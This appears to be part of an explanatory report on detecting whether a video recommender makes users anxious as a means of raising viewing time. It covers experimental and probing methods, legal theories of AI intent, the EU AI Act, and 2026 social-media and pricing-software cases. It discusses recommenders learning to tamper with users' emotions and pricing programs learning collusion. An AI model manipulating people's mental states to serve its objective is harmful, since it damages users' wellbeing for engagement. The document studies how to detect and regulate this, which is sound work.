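Suppose a regulator suspects that a video app makes its users anxious because anxious people watch more. Simulations have shown that a recommender can learn user tampering, but they are not evidence about this app. The regulator's investigators would have to establish the following, roughly in this order:

1. The harm forms a pattern and is more than a collection of complaints.
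2. The recommender's choices cause it.
3. The recommender predicts it.
4. The recommender would choose differently if the harm stopped serving its objective.
5. Bugs, misrecognition, side effects and human decisions do not explain the findings equally well.

To look for a *pattern*, investigators could ask a random sample of consenting adults to fill in an anxiety questionnaire every two weeks. One common questionnaire, the GAD-7, has seven questions and gives a score from 0 to 21. For the same people, the company would need to supply four kinds of log:

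- the videos the recommender considered, including those it didn't show, with their scores;
- what each person watched, and when she left and came back;
- the version of the model in use, its reward, and the data from each retraining;
- every manual change to the ranking, and every live test that decided which version to keep.

The rejected videos matter because they would show whether the recommender often gave up a likelier click in order to show something alarming.

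Establishing the cause takes an experiment, because people who are already anxious may look for alarming videos. Half the sample would keep the usual recommender, and the other half would get one that shows alarming videos no more often than random selection would. If anxiety rose only in the group with the usual recommender, the recommender's choices would be the cause. The sample should include many new users, because the experiment on X found effects from switching an algorithm on but not from switching it off.

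Researchers could test whether the recommender *predicts* anxiety by training a probe to predict people's later questionnaire scores from the network's activations. They would compare it with a probe given only the viewing history, and with one trained on a network with random weights. If the recommender's activations gave clearly better predictions than either comparison probe, the researchers could alter them so that the probe predicts that the person will stay calm, and check whether the ranking changes. This kind of intervention showed that the chess and Sokoban networks used the information. If the probe found nothing, the recommender probably would not predict the anxiety, although its training might still have favoured videos that cause it.

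The *adaptation* experiment matters most for separating means from side effects. Each sum in the invented figures below lists the minutes someone watches today, then the minutes she watches over the following week.

| Why alarming videos do well | Alarming video | Calm video | Calm video, if she becomes anxious anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety brings people back | 4 + 60 = 64 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 5 + 60 = 65 |
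| They are more gripping | 6 + 50 = 56 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 5 + 50 = 55 |

A recommender rewarded for all this viewing selects the alarming video in both rows. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the anxiety only in the first row, where the calm video would be the better choice if the anxiety were guaranteed whichever video it showed.

It would be unethical to make sure that people become anxious, but the company could retrain a copy of the recommender with the following week's viewing always counted as 50 minutes. In the first row, the alarming video would then be worth 54 and the calm one 55, so the copy should switch to the calm one. In the second row, it should keep showing the alarming video. The company would also have to retrain another copy with the original reward for comparison, because retraining alone can change what a recommender shows.

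Even a switch wouldn't prove that anxiety was the reason, since people might come back to find out how a story ended. In a further trial, researchers could show a short, reassuring explanation after each alarming video. If the explanation kept people calm, they came back less often, and a recommender retrained on their behaviour dropped the videos, then anxiety was probably why the videos had brought people back.

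Some other explanations would still need checking. Human reviewers could label a sample of videos to see whether the software misclassifies alarming ones as comedy, and engineers could replay the logs through corrected code to rule out a bug. The record of manual changes would show whether staff had raised the weight on news or on angry comments. Records of live tests would show whether managers had chosen between versions by long-term viewing. That could have favoured versions that made viewers anxious, even if each version learned only from immediate clicks. Uploaders may also have responded to the ranking by making more alarming videos, so the experiments should use a fixed collection of videos.

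If all of this evidence supported the same conclusion, it would be reasonable to say that the recommender, together with its retraining, makes people anxious as a means of increasing viewing. A frozen recommender that fails the prediction test could still have come from such a process, but it wouldn't have the intent that Ashton describes.

The investigation would also change the company's position. Before it, managers might honestly not have known about the harm. If they read the results and left the recommender running, they would be knowingly accepting it. Whether they would then obliquely intend the harm is less clear, because near-certainty is easy to reach with a large audience. If a feed seriously harms one user in 100,000, independently of the others, the probability that it harms at least one of a million users is

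1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

Ashton makes the same point about automation, where small risks repeated many times become near-certainties. But car makers also know that some of their cars will kill people, and courts normally ask whether the risk was reasonable rather than treating the deaths as murder.

### Judging the risk and not the intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intent might let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care. In their view, a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

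They also explain why the law often does require proof of what a human defendant was thinking. People who fear punishment for an honest mistake may keep quiet or avoid doing useful things. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so this reason doesn't apply to it. (For a person who publishes a language model's output, Ayres and Balkin would keep the ordinary rules of defamation with some adjustments, because people do have intentions and decide what to publish.)

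On this view, the regulator in the anxiety case needn't examine the network. It would first show that the recommender caused harm the company could have foreseen, then ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. This approach also covers errors and side effects, which a search for intent would miss and which account for most of the known harm from narrow systems.

Popa reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds in *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals, but argues that they depend on human goals and values built into their design, and so cannot be morally responsible. Somebody at the video app chose viewing time as the objective, decided how long to count it and released the result, even if nobody there wanted anxious users. Popa's argument is about who is to blame,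 so a learned policy could still pursue something its makers never had in mind.

A compromise is to treat a program's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without treating the program as a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to do so, drawing on experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Most narrow systems would be weak candidates for this treatment.

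Ayres and Balkin have the better case on who should pay, because a victim's injury is the same whether the software caused it as a means or as a side effect. But engineers can't use their standard to work out which repair will work. A filter may be enough if alarming videos are merely gripping, but if viewers' anxiety itself increases the system's reward, the company will have to change the reward.

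European law already covers both objective and effect. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, which also applies to either objective or effect, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

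The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone set out to distort behaviour, and the Act's preamble says that an intention to cause significant harm isn't necessary either. Purpose still matters in part, because the Act describes the manipulative techniques it bans as "purposefully" manipulative. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people has no such word, which could make it easier to apply to a recommender that harms children. But a feed that makes people anxious would not automatically break either rule, because the regulator would also have to show that it distorted their behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

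### The social-media trials of 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman called Kaley. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine, and that she blamed features including recommendation algorithms and autoplay for her depression and suicidal thoughts. Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn people.

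The jury awarded $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%. Half of the total was punitive damages, which followed a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. That finding doesn't necessarily mean the companies intended to hurt the plaintiff, because in California "malice" also covers despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) says the jury concluded the apps were deliberately built to be addictive. Even if they were, a company can aim to make people use an app compulsively without aiming to make them depressed.

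Meta and Google both said they would appeal, and Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social-media site. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

In a larger case, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children* reports that Meta settled with 47 states in August, about a week into the trial and before a verdict. Court papers put the maximum payment at $16.68 billion, and Meta denied wrongdoing. In New Mexico, according to the same report, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, and a judge later added $567 million after finding that the company had created a public nuisance.

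The documents and testimony are better evidence of intent than the sums are. In Los Angeles, jurors saw a Meta document about bringing in children as "tweens" to win teenagers. At the Oakland trial, George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that his team was not allowed to make safety settings the default for teenagers because of fears that they would spend less time on the app. *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also describes a 2023 chat in which Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained that lawyers had removed figures on teenagers' exposure to suicide and self-injury content from a presentation to executives. He noted that children were more than twice as likely as adults to be shown dangerous content.

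If Volichenko's account is right, it is fairly direct evidence of what managers wanted. His testimony suggests that Meta would have accepted the safer settings if teenagers were certain to spend just as long on the app. If so, by Ward and colleagues' definition, time on the app was the intended result, and the harm to teenagers was a side effect that the company knew about or risked.

None of this evidence shows that Meta's ranking software selected distressing posts because distress kept people online. A recommender that only follows what teenagers click on, or what their friends share, could also produce the pattern in Fogu's figure. The Los Angeles jury didn't have to decide between these explanations, because it was judging how the companies designed their products and what they knew.

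The settlement also deals mostly with design. According to the Associated Press's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026), Meta agreed to daily time limits for children, an end to push notifications during school hours, and tighter controls on harmful content. A hard time limit would reduce the extra use a recommender could produce by keeping a child anxious, whether or not any recommender has learned to do so.

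### Pricing software in court

Pricing cases are easiest to judge when people made an agreement and used software to carry it out. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors. He had written code to set prices according to their agreement, so the harmful purpose was clearly human, as it was in the Volkswagen case.

In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company that recommends rents to landlords, over its use of shared data. The complaint quoted a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data to suggest rents, and who called this "classic price fixing". The remark is evidence of what a customer understood, regardless of how the algorithm works. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to settle without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the software from using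 competitors' private data to set current rents, and any private data it trains on must be at least a year old.

In 2024, a federal judge dismissed the Las Vegas hotel guests' lawsuit over the Rainmaker software, partly because they hadn't plausibly claimed that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data, and because the hotels were free to reject its recommendations. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. By then the guests had dropped the claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the court held that separate licences for the same software did not restrain competition.

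These cases were decided on agreements and data, and none of the courts had to decide whether a program had learned on its own to keep prices high, as programs did in the collusion experiments. The RealPage settlement could provide some evidence on that question because it roughly matches the test suggested earlier, in which pricing programs lose access to rivals' private data. Researchers would have to allow for ordinary changes in the housing market.
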